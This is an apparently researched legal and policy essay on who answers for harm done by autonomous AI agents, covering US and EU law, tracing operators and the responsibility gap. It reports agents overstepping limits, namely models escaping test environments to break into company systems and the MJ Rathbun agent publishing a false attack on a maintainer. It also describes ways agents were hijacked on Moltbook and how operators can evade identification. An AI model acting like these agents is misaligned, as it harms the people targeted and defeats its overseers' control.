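The FTC's record on agents is also short. *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) counts at least 13 AI cases since September 2024, all about deceptive marketing. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. No court has ruled yet on whether Section 5 covers an agent's unplanned act.

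None of this would help Shambaugh much, because private individuals can't sue under Section 5 and it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who sells nothing. Section 5 would be easier to apply to the agent Kai Gritun, which advertised paid help with OpenClaw, if its advertising had deceived anyone.

### Negligence: careless people don't need to intend anything

Negligence is the most natural claim against an inattentive operator. The person suing must show that the operator owed them a duty of care and that failing to meet it caused a kind of harm the law compensates. California defines this duty broadly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary says people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

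This claim doesn't require proof that the operator intended or knew about the harm. The court compares the operator's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so "I never meant it to attack anyone" is irrelevant. "I didn't know" helps the operator only if a reasonable operator wouldn't have known either.

No court seems to have decided how closely a reasonable operator must supervise a personal agent that can write to strangers. A lawyer could start with the software's own advice, such as the lines about caution in public that OpenClaw's default soul document had in February 2026. An operator who removed those lines, or who told the agent to answer maintainers without asking, would have trouble arguing that they took ordinary care. An operator who left the defaults alone and checked the agent's blog each evening would have a decent argument.

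The bigger obstacle is the type of harm. In negligence cases, courts readily award compensation for injuries and damaged property, but they are much more reluctant to do so for purely financial losses between strangers. Someone who lost only time and patience has an even weaker claim. If an agent sends a false security report and a volunteer loses a weekend to it, the volunteer may get nothing even if the operator was careless. The same goes for the hours that DataFusion maintainers spent on unwanted pull requests. The claim would be far stronger if an agent wiped a maintainer's disk.

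### Why the comparison with an employee fails

If MJ Rathbun had been a human employee whose job was to write a company blog, the employer might well have been liable for a defamatory post without having read it. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was blameless. People call these programs "agents", so they might expect the same rule to apply.

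An operator probably can't escape liability just by saying that the agent acted alone. In American law, an agent in the legal sense has to be a person. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law from 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. An operator therefore can't argue that the program was acting for its own purposes, as an employer can sometimes argue about an employee. But an employer's automatic liability for an employee's actions doesn't carry over either, so the victim has to prove that the operator was at fault.

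Oddly, someone who hires a person to post on their behalf takes on more legal risk than someone who gives the same job to software that is less predictable and runs around the clock. There is a fair argument for extending the employer's liability rule to AI agents by analogy, but no court is known to have done so.

### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law already covers unsupervised software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Ontario has a similar rule, so when Meta's agent Muse accepted ten dollars for Matt Robb's keyboard in Toronto, the fact that Robb didn't know about the offer would not by itself have undone the sale.

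A contract made through an agent still needs the ordinary elements, including an offer, an acceptance and something of value on each side. The federal law on electronic signatures also expressly requires that the software's action be attributable to the person the contract would bind. Attribution is simple when someone deliberately connects an agent to their account, but much harder if a stranger has taken the agent over or the agent exceeded a limit its user had set. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected.

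Some contract disputes do depend on somebody's state of mind, as in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate without any human involvement. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the other side must have known they rested on a mistake. Programs can't know things in the legal sense, so the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. He hadn't known of any mistake, and the exchange lost.

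That worked because the program always did the same thing given the same input. The person who sets up an OpenClaw agent can't foresee its choices in the same way, so a court would learn less by asking what they had in mind. It is still unsettled whose knowledge counts when such an agent makes a contract.

### Hacking laws that require intent

The defence is strongest in criminal law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and, depending on the offence, obtains information or causes damage. If an operator asks an agent to fix bugs and it breaks into someone's computer, the operator didn't intend that access. The agent may have planned the intrusion in detail, but the law doesn't treat it as a person capable of intent.

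This became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the statute covers a company in that position. Alston & Bird (2026) is sure that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but finds an agent's unplanned act harder to classify. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, says an agent might do something that would be a criminal offence if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

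Weil's warning is right about intent-based offences, but sometimes the operator does have intent. If the operator ordered the break-in, the agent is just the means. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, if a person believed something was very probably true and took active steps to avoid finding out. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to stop asking about comments, which looks like avoidance, but nothing in the public record suggests that the operator thought an attack was likely.

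Victims can also sue under the hacking statute, but only over conduct that violates it, so they face the same difficulty proving intent in civil court. They can still bring a negligence claim. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm telling a Senate hearing that the "genius" of the common law is its ability to apply old principles to new situations.

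Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the statute. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators' bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer could be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, while an operator could be liable only if it knew that the agent was acting recklessly. Someone who never checked on the agent would therefore find it easier to avoid liability as an operator than as a developer.

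None of this would apply to MJ Rathbun's attack, because the agent used public information and its own accounts. Stalking and harassment offences also typically require intent.

### Defamation and the agent's false article

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist gives an agent a blog and a broad goal, and the agent publishes a false attack on a named maintainer. In American law, the maintainer's main claim is defamation. The table applies the elements of defamation to the hobbyist and to somebody who did not know the agent was on their machine or using their account.

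| What the maintainer must show | The hobbyist | The person who didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A false and damaging statement of fact | Invented personal details could qualify; calling someone insecure is probably opinion | The same |
| The statement is about the maintainer | Yes, it names them | The same |
| The defendant published it to others | Probably, by setting up the blog and telling the agent to post | Probably not, having done nothing to publish it |
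| If the maintainer is a private person: carelessness about the truth | Arguable, since nobody checked the article | No, unless they found the agent and let it continue |
| If the maintainer is a public figure: the defendant knew it was false or seriously doubted it | Very hard to show if they never read it | No |
| Harm to reputation | Depends on the article and its readers; courts sometimes presume it | The same |

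Most of the difficulty in a defamation case is in proving fault. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and letting an opinionated agent write about real people without checking its work might well be negligent. A public figure has to prove what the publisher actually thought, and the model's "thoughts" don't count. An operator who never saw the article can't have doubted its accuracy.

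The public-figure rule therefore favors operators who don't read what their agents publish. Courts can still treat a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as evidence of bad faith, but indifference alone isn't enough. A volunteer maintainer is probably a private person under this rule, although a well-known one such as Linus Torvalds might not be. English law is stricter with publishers because the target generally doesn't have to prove fault, though they do have to show serious harm to their reputation.

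The nearest American decision on AI is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The only person who saw the claim, a journalist, didn't believe it, and the court found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent. An article on a public blog is different because it's meant for strangers, who don't see the warnings that appear in a chat window. No court is known to have decided whether an operator "publishes" what their agent writes unprompted.

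An operator might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects people who host content created by somebody else. It probably protects GitHub but is a poor fit for the operator, because "somebody else" must be a person or entity. Software that the operator set up is neither, though that point is also unsettled.

The operator's position gets worse once they know about the article. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a bar owner could be liable for defamatory writing on the wall of the men's toilet, even though he hadn't written or requested it, if he knew about it and didn't remove it within a reasonable time. Courts haven't always extended this reasoning to websites, but a blog the operator controls is a good candidate. MJ Rathbun's operator heard that the agent had upset people and left the article online for days. To deny knowing what it said, they would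 have to say they still hadn't read it, which is possible but unlikely to impress a jury.

Shambaugh has said he didn't consider the article libellous. Even a target with a stronger claim would first have to find the operator.

### The hobbyist under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "deployers", people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, unless they use it in "a personal non-professional activity". This exception probably covers a hobbyist who runs an agent out of curiosity, but it doesn't cover a freelancer whose agent advertises for clients. It is less clear whether it covers someone who uses an agent to send out hundreds of pull requests to impress employers.

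The exception arguably shouldn't cover public posting at all. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's highest court held that a Swedish volunteer who put information about her parish colleagues on a web page had gone beyond "purely personal or household" activity, because anyone on the internet could read it. That case concerned data protection law, which is worded differently from the AI Act, and the court hasn't ruled on whether the same reasoning applies to the Act.

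The answer affects the transparency duties in Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This lets deployers choose between labelling the text and answering for it, which seems sensible. An attack on a maintainer's conduct might count as a matter of public interest, but a typo fix wouldn't.

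Article 50 also places a duty on providers, the people who develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name. They must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. The personal-use exception applies only to deployers, and the Act's general exemption for free software doesn't extend to Article 50, so OpenClaw's developers may have duties here. A hobbyist who has built an agent and given it a name could conceivably have them too, though it would be a stretch to treat someone who only edited a text file as the developer of an AI system.

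In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would give providers more time to put machine-readable marks on AI output but leave the personal-use exception unchanged. In any case, breaking Article 50 leads to fines and doesn't itself entitle a victim to compensation.

#### The new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume some of what the person would otherwise have to prove.

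The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- **Covered:** death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.
- **Covered:** damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work.
- **Covered:** destroyed or corrupted data, unless somebody used the data for professional purposes.
- **Not covered by itself:** purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy. Damage to reputation isn't on the list either.

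If a faulty commercial agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim under the directive, but a maintainer who reads lies about himself has no claim unless the experience causes a medically recognised illness. The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a hobbyist who only runs an agent isn't normally a defendant. It exempts free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects OpenClaw's volunteers but not a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product.

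The Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against careless operators therefore depend on each country's own law.

Data protection law may be the target's best route if the operator lives in the EU. Publishing personal details can make the operator a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation. A person harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the controller must prove they were not responsible. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's highest court held that a controller can't escape liability merely by blaming someone under its authority who ignored instructions. Blaming a program probably wouldn't work any better, but the court hasn't ruled on that.

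### The person who didn't know an agent was there

Some developers got OpenClaw through a tampered release of Cline. If one of those copies had become a working agent and sent a harmful change to a stranger's project, the law would be more lenient toward the developer who had received it.

A negligence claim would probably fail because the developer did nothing careless, even if they missed the public warning two days later. That would change if they found OpenClaw running and left it there.

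A contract made by the agent probably wouldn't bind the developer, who hadn't chosen the agent to act for them. The other party could point to the developer's name on the account, but would normally need to show that the developer had done something to suggest the agent had authority. The developer also didn't intend to enter anyone's computer. The intruder who published the release clearly meant to tamper with other people's machines, and could be prosecuted under the hacking statute if identified.

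AB 316 shouldn't prevent the developer from arguing that they didn't know the agent was there. California hasn't banned that defence, and the developer hadn't "used" the agent in any ordinary sense. They would not be a deployer under EU law either, because the agent wasn't operating under their authority.

The developer using the tool might have a claim against the company that made it. Under the new EU directive, poor security can make software defective, and a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced just because a third party exploited the weakness. If a future release compromised like Cline's destroyed a European user's personal files, the user could sue the company without finding the intruder. The user would have to show that the tool was supplied commercially and that a defect in it had let the intruder in.

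### Strict liability

Strict liability makes somebody pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. Courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives, where serious harm can occur even when everyone is careful. Its supporters want to extend it to AI, partly because fault is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the company that made a model keeps the evidence about its design and training to itself.

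Another argument for strict liability is that it places the risk on those who benefit. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) holds that it would shift risk from society to companies that expect vast revenues. The same reasoning applies on a small scale to an operator who enjoys the experiment while a maintainer deals with the results. Strict liability would also remove the advantage of not monitoring the agent, since operators would owe the same amount however much of its activity they had reviewed.

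The existing proposals are mostly aimed at bigger targets, however:

- The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers only the most powerful systems and catastrophic harm.
- Ohm would apply strict liability to both developers and deployers, but for deaths and serious injuries linked to cyberattacks, as LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue them.

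The first two would not cover a smear against a maintainer, because it is neither catastrophic nor fatal. Trahan's draft might allow some claims against the company behind the model, but it leaves out the operator. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would hold a deployer liable for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. Lawyers would dispute whether rewriting a soul document is a substantial modification.

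The main objection to strict liability is that it makes careful people pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented. Someone who reads every draft and limits the agent to one project would still have to pay if something slipped through. Free software developers have an even stronger objection, because they earn nothing from each copy, can't set a price that covers the risk, and don't know who is using their work. The disclaimer in a free software licence may bind the user who accepts it, but it doesn't bind a stranger whom the user's agent harms. If OpenClaw's developers had to pay for every agent that misbehaved, they would have good reason to stop giving it away. Many of the people harmed by agents also write free software, so a rule meant to protect them would expose them to the same liability.

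The EU's exemption for non-commercial software answers that part of the objection well. The harder question is whether operators should face strict liability. To see what it would change, suppose an unsupervised agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of doing $10,000 worth of harm, an average of $10 a month. Checking its drafts takes $3 worth of time a month and halves the risk. The table gives the operator's average monthly cost, first if victims can always find the operator and then if they can do so only half the time.

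| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, always found | $10 | $10 |
| Careful, always found | $3 | $8 |
| Careless, found half the time | $5 | $5 |
| Careful, found half the time | $3 | $5.50 |

If victims can always find the operator, checking the drafts costs the operator less than not checking under both rules. Strict liability costs a careful operator $5 more, which is the remaining risk that victims would otherwise bear. It's reasonable to think the operator should pay it, since nobody asked the victims whether they wanted the agent around. Strict liability would also give even careful operators a reason to run fewer agents, which negligence doesn't.

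If victims can find only half the operators, carelessness costs an operator slightly less than care under strict liability. Under negligence, care is still cheaper in the table, but only because the figures are based on victims proving carelessness every time. If they could prove it half the time, a careless operator's average cost would fall to $2.50, less than the $3 spent on checking. An operator whom nobody can find pays nothing under either rule.

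## Tracing an agent to the person behind it

Everything an agent does in public appears under an account name, but that name may not reveal who is behind the agent. Scott Shambaugh called MJ Rathbun "untraceable" even though he had its GitHub account, its blog and 59 hours of activity records.

Researchers, companies and government agencies have proposed labels, verified identifiers, signed permissions and better logs, in addition to existing court orders. These measures would help a good deal with careless operators who are willing to answer for their agents, but much less with those determined to hide. Some could make things worse for people who don't know an agent is running.

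### Where the trail ends

Suppose an agent publishes lies about a maintainer, and the maintainer wants to know who runs it. GitHub has the email address behind the account and probably some records of the internet connections it used. These may not reveal the person's name, because anyone can open a free account with a throwaway address and connect through a service that hides their location.

The agent's software doesn't provide another way to identify the operator. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own machine, so no central company has a list of customers.

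The company that supplies the model may know more. People usually pay for heavy use, so the provider often has billing details. It also receives the agent's recent instructions each time the agent calls the model. If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, the order probably passed through the provider whose model wrote the article. But an outsider wouldn't know which provider to ask, and the operator was switching between several. An operator can also run a model on their own computer. No provider has any records then, and, as The Shamblog points out, the AI companies' safeguards don't help either.

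### Counting the people on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, linked agents to people by having owners claim them through accounts on X, according to Weidener and colleagues. The public learned how many owners there were only because of a security failure. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes finding a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The database had no access rules, so the researchers could use the key to read the table of owners, which had about 17,000 entries for 1.5 million registered agents.

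This is good evidence that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people. But the figure counts owner accounts, and one person can have several. The average of 88 agents per owner may not be typical either, since Moltbook didn't limit registrations and a few people with scripts could have created most of the agents. Many of the agents may never have posted. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified only 175,036 agents in 61 days of data, although Moltbook had reported 2.6 million by mid-February.

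Even a correct owner record didn't prove who had written a post. Wiz found that people could post as "agents" with a simple web request, and that the exposed keys let a stranger take over any agent on the site. Desmarais reports in *AI or human?* that Peter Girnus, a product manager, said he had posed as an agent to write one of Moltbook's most viral posts, a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans".

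#### What posting times can show

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to try to distinguish human prompting from automatic activity. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

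For example, an agent that posts every four hours scores 0. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours between posts has the same average gap but scores about 1.3, so Li would class it as human-influenced.

By this test, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Shambaugh's figure of 54% for humans posing as agents appears to come from this study, but the study's figure is a share of accounts, not of activity, and "human-influenced" includes real agents whose owners sometimes prompt them.

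Regular posting times are much better evidence of an agent than irregular ones are of a human. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that no human posts on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But it lists ordinary reasons for an agent to post irregularly, such as answering a mention or running on a laptop that somebody shut down. The 13-hour gap in the example could have occurred because a laptop was closed overnight.

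Li's figures also changed a lot between versions. Desmarais reports an earlier analysis in which 27% of accounts looked autonomous and 37% looked human. Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and the exclusion of comments. Promotional language and the owners' X profiles, which might also reveal human involvement, showed no relationship with timing.

The main evidence for Li's method therefore comes from the period after Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, as one would expect if attentive owners came back first. But Li attributes a rise in regular accounts over the next few days to their having needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first explanation.

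*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study matched 10,659 agents to their owners and looked for signs of a human timetable, such as very few posts overnight or more than 12 hours of silence. It flagged only 942 agents (8.8%) as possibly human-controlled. The two studies used different samples and tests, and they expected different rhythms, 30 minutes in this study and at least four hours in Li's. Weidener and colleagues cite another analysis that found no reliable four-hour rhythm. Neither study's percentage reliably estimates how much people prompted their agents.

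Posting times also can't reveal instructions that a person wrote in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules. An agent could post at perfectly regular intervals while carrying out its owner's plan to send spam.

Timing is more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that together wrote about 32% of all comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Somebody probably coordinated them, but the pattern doesn't show who.

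### Code that shows no sign of an agent

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of trace:

- a bot account that belongs to the agent
- a standard phrase in the message attached to a commit
- a tag that the tool adds to the developer's name
- a configuration file for the tool.

Researchers found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Most were identifiable only by a phrase in the commit message. A search for Claude Code's bot account alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

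Some tools left even fewer traces. The configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, appeared in 28,909 projects, but the researchers found no commits they could identify as Cursor's. OpenAI's Codex left only 843 identifiable commits, although a separate census counted 814,522 pull requests from it. Developers often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name.

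The researchers checked 495 detections by hand. Those based on bot accounts were all correct, while those based on message phrases were correct in 75% of cases in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. A configuration file shows that somebody set up a tool, but not that they used it. The biggest limitation is that nobody can count the commits that left no trace, so the totals are minimums. In a small check from inside Bashi AI, about two thirds of the pull requests that Adam Manji linked to agents carried no marker.

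Even a perfect record of this sort would mostly identify tools. A maintainer who sees Claude credited as co-author can't tell from that line who was running Claude.

### Ways to connect an agent to a person

Shambaugh has called for "policy around AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and for platforms to have a duty to enforce it. He argues on The Shamblog that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame or ignore. Of his four demands, the platform duties would probably make the most difference. GitHub already holds an account's owner responsible, but it may not know who the owner is.

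The table sets out the main mechanisms, most of which could work together.

| Mechanism | Who issues it | Who checks it | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disclosure | The operator or the agent's software | Anyone who reads the profile or message | People may take the agent for a human |
| Identifier bound to a verified operator | A body that has checked the operator's identity | The website where the agent acts | The website can restrict the account, if it realises an agent is using it |
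| Signed delegation | The operator, through a login service | The website, before the agent acts | The website can't tell what the operator allowed |
| Logs | The model provider, the platform or the operator | An investigator who gets access | Everyone depends on the operator's account of events |
| Unmasking order | A court | The company that holds the details, which may object | The company normally keeps the name private |

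**Visible disclosure** takes the least effort. Khosravani and Mockus want commits to include a standard line showing AI involvement, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line programmers use to vouch for their right to submit code. The line would make agents easier to count, but to help someone with a complaint, it would also need to include a way to contact the operator.

**Identifiers** go further because somebody verifies them. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram argues that each agent should have its own verifiable identity tied to an accountable owner. Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but researchers with no such product have made similar proposals. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues compare the idea to the identifiers that individual aircraft carry, and note that investigators may not know whom to investigate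 after an incident if AI systems have no IDs.

**Signed delegation** adds a statement of what the agent may do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents one design, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* by Tobin South and colleagues. In simplified form, such a system works like this:

1. The operator logs in to a service that knows who they are.
2. The agent receives its own credential and a signed statement that names the operator, the permitted actions and an expiry date.
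3. The agent shows these to a website when it wants to act.
4. The website verifies the signature and refuses any action that the statement doesn't cover.

An operator could sign a statement allowing an agent only to open pull requests in two named projects until Friday. The agent then couldn't publish an article on any website that checked the statement. But if the operator had allowed blogging, as MJ Rathbun's did, the permission would be valid and the website would publish the attack. A signed statement proves what the operator allowed in general, but not that they approved a specific article. It would still settle some arguments, since the operator couldn't later deny having allowed the agent to blog.

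**Logs** are the best evidence of what an operator asked for, but the person who needs them often doesn't have them, as Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts. A provider's log could show whether anybody ordered the attack on Shambaugh. An operator's own log is weaker evidence because the operator can edit it.

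#### Unmasking orders

In the United States, someone who wants to sue an anonymous person can usually file a case against "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform. Many courts want to see evidence before they allow it, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), an influential New Jersey decision, the court set out these steps:

1. The person suing must try to notify the anonymous poster, who can then object.
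2. They must identify the exact statements they are suing over.
3. They must produce enough evidence to support each element of their claim.
4. The court then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Other states use variations of this test. It protects critics from companies that sue only to identify them, but it also prevents a person with a weak claim from getting a name. Shambaugh called the article about him defamatory on The Shamblog in February, although he told an interviewer in March that he didn't consider it libellous. If he had sued, the third step might have been difficult, because much of the article was opinion about his motives. A maintainer who had lost only a weekend to a false bug report would struggle too.

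Even a successful order produces only the information the company has. That may be just a throwaway address, and tracing it may require a second order that produces a false name.

### The state of the standards

The main American effort is at NIST, the federal standards agency. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project on identifying agents, linking them to users and recording their actions. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

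The project would begin with agents inside businesses, which is sensible because a company can control both its agents and the systems they use. The proposal leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, so the first results won't deal with an agent like MJ Rathbun. Later work could cover public and individual agents.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them, and warned people against sharing their passwords with agents. Many of the technical parts already exist, such as OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over the password. NIST concedes that consumer agents are a harder case, because a website may not be able to tell an agent from the person whose login it is using. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that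 develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

In October, NIST published the second post in the same series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts to verify agents and add human approval, also underway at FIDO and at GLEIF, which oversees identity codes for companies. An official, Doug Cossa, said in August that the US government had no unified identity system for its own agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

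### Three people the proposals would affect

#### A careless but honest operator

Someone might give an agent a broad goal, forget about it, and be mortified to learn that it had bothered forty maintainers. In a case like this, a label with a working contact address would solve most of the problem. AI Village's emails had one, and within a day of the email to Rob Pike, Sage told its agents to stop.

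Verification adds less, because this person wouldn't lie about who they are. But they might well forget to fill in a profile, so the agent's software should attach the identifier by default. An expiry date on the agent's permission to post would help even more. If permission ran out after two days, an operator who came back after a week would find that the agent had stopped on its own.

#### An operator who wants to stay hidden

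An operator can leave off the agent's identifying label, register its account as a human's and use a local model. A rule that requires identifiers only for agents therefore depends on people admitting that they are running one. A rule that requires everybody to prove their identity would be harder to avoid, but it would also end anonymous accounts for humans.

A platform could ask for identification only when an account behaves like an agent, for example by working for 59 hours without a break. The operator could avoid triggering the check by scheduling breaks for the agent. They could also pay someone to register for them, or use a stolen identity.

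Identifiers might still reduce the damage. If most honest operators used them, websites could set stricter limits for unidentified accounts, and an agent without one would reach fewer people, though beginners without identifiers would face the same limits. The extra trouble would also deter some operators from experimenting, but probably not a determined harasser.

#### Someone who doesn't know an agent is running

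Accurate tracing can still lead to the wrong conclusion about who is responsible. Suppose the copy of OpenClaw included in the tampered Cline release had become a working agent and used a developer's GitHub login. The account, internet connection and computer would all point to the developer.

A verified identifier could make this worse if the intruder managed to use it, because people would trust it more than an ordinary account name. NIST warns that many access tokens work for anyone who holds them, and that people often leave them unprotected in ordinary files. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says the site's exposed tokens would have let an attacker act as somebody else's agent.

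Some newer, better designs tie a token to a secret key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key. A login device that requires a physical touch would make it hard for software to sign a delegation unnoticed. Logs could also help clear the developer. If a provider's records showed that a stranger's account had paid for the model, they would be better evidence than the developer's word.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

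Many people have good reasons to publish without their names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A dissident might use an agent to publish reports anonymously, and many programmers contribute to open source under invented names. An identity rule for agents could affect all of them, especially if humans had to prove they weren't agents.

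An operator who says an agent acted alone is in a slightly odd position, asking for protection as a speaker while denying that they chose the words. That is a reason for a court to look closely at the particular case, but it doesn't justify identifying every operator in advance.

Records also create privacy risks. Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs and user identifiers can become a form of surveillance. An agent's logs may contain messages from people who never agreed to deal with the agent, as well as the operator's own files. A register of owners can also leak. Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses, including those of people who had only signed up for a future product.

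One reply is to use pseudonymous identifiers. A trusted body would check the operator's identity once and issue a code that doesn't reveal it. Websites would see only the code. They could block it, pass on complaints or ask the issuer to suspend it. The issuer would disclose the operator's name only under a court order. Jenkins and colleagues suggest related protections, including audit trails with different levels of access and "selective disclosure", or revealing to each person only the facts they are entitled to know.

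This is a reasonable compromise, but it has drawbacks. If an operator has the same code everywhere, a project can warn others about a troublesome agent, but anyone can also piece together everything the operator's agents do. Separate codes for each website would protect privacy better, but an operator banned from one site could start afresh on the next. The issuer's records could also leak, or a government that wants to identify its critics could force the issuer to hand them over. Splitting the records between two organisations would reduce the danger of a leak more than the danger of government demands.

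Shambaugh used a simple version of the idea. He invited MJ Rathbun's operator to contact him anonymously and prove the connection by posting a unique key on one of the agent's accounts. This could show that the person controlled the agent without revealing their name. That would be enough for most complaints, because a maintainer who wants an agent to stop needs to reach somebody who can stop it, and needs that person's legal name only to sue.

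## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Even after a maintainer reaches the person behind an agent, that person may truthfully say they neither ordered nor could have predicted what it did. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases. Their argument would apply even if every agent's operator could be identified and contacted.

The conclusion holds for fewer cases than it first seems. Many operators who say "the agent did it" made careless choices earlier, and it is fair to blame them for those choices. Others did nothing wrong but still owe the victim an explanation or some help clearing up.

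### The responsibility gap

The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for machines that go on learning while people use them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The people who make or operate a learning machine lack this control over its particular actions, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since they started it.
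3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias argues for the first two premises and mostly assumes the third. In one of his examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings, and making errors is part of how it learns. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, describes such cases as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us assign and the amount we feel somebody should bear.

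The second premise fits an OpenClaw agent only partly. The underlying model is a neural network, which Matthias calls a black box because nobody can simply read what it has learned. But much of what the agent picks up in use goes into plain-text files. Matthias is far less worried about older systems that store their knowledge as written rules, because people can inspect and correct them. An operator who reads a soul document can see that a line such as "Don't stand down" has appeared, even though they can't tell from it what the agent will post tomorrow.

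Matthias also argues that people often can't supervise these machines, for instance when one computer runs sixteen lifts in real time. Supervising MJ Rathbun would have been easier. Checking every action would have been tedious, but the operator could have read a blog post about a named person in a few minutes. The operator lacked control largely because they had chosen not to exercise it.

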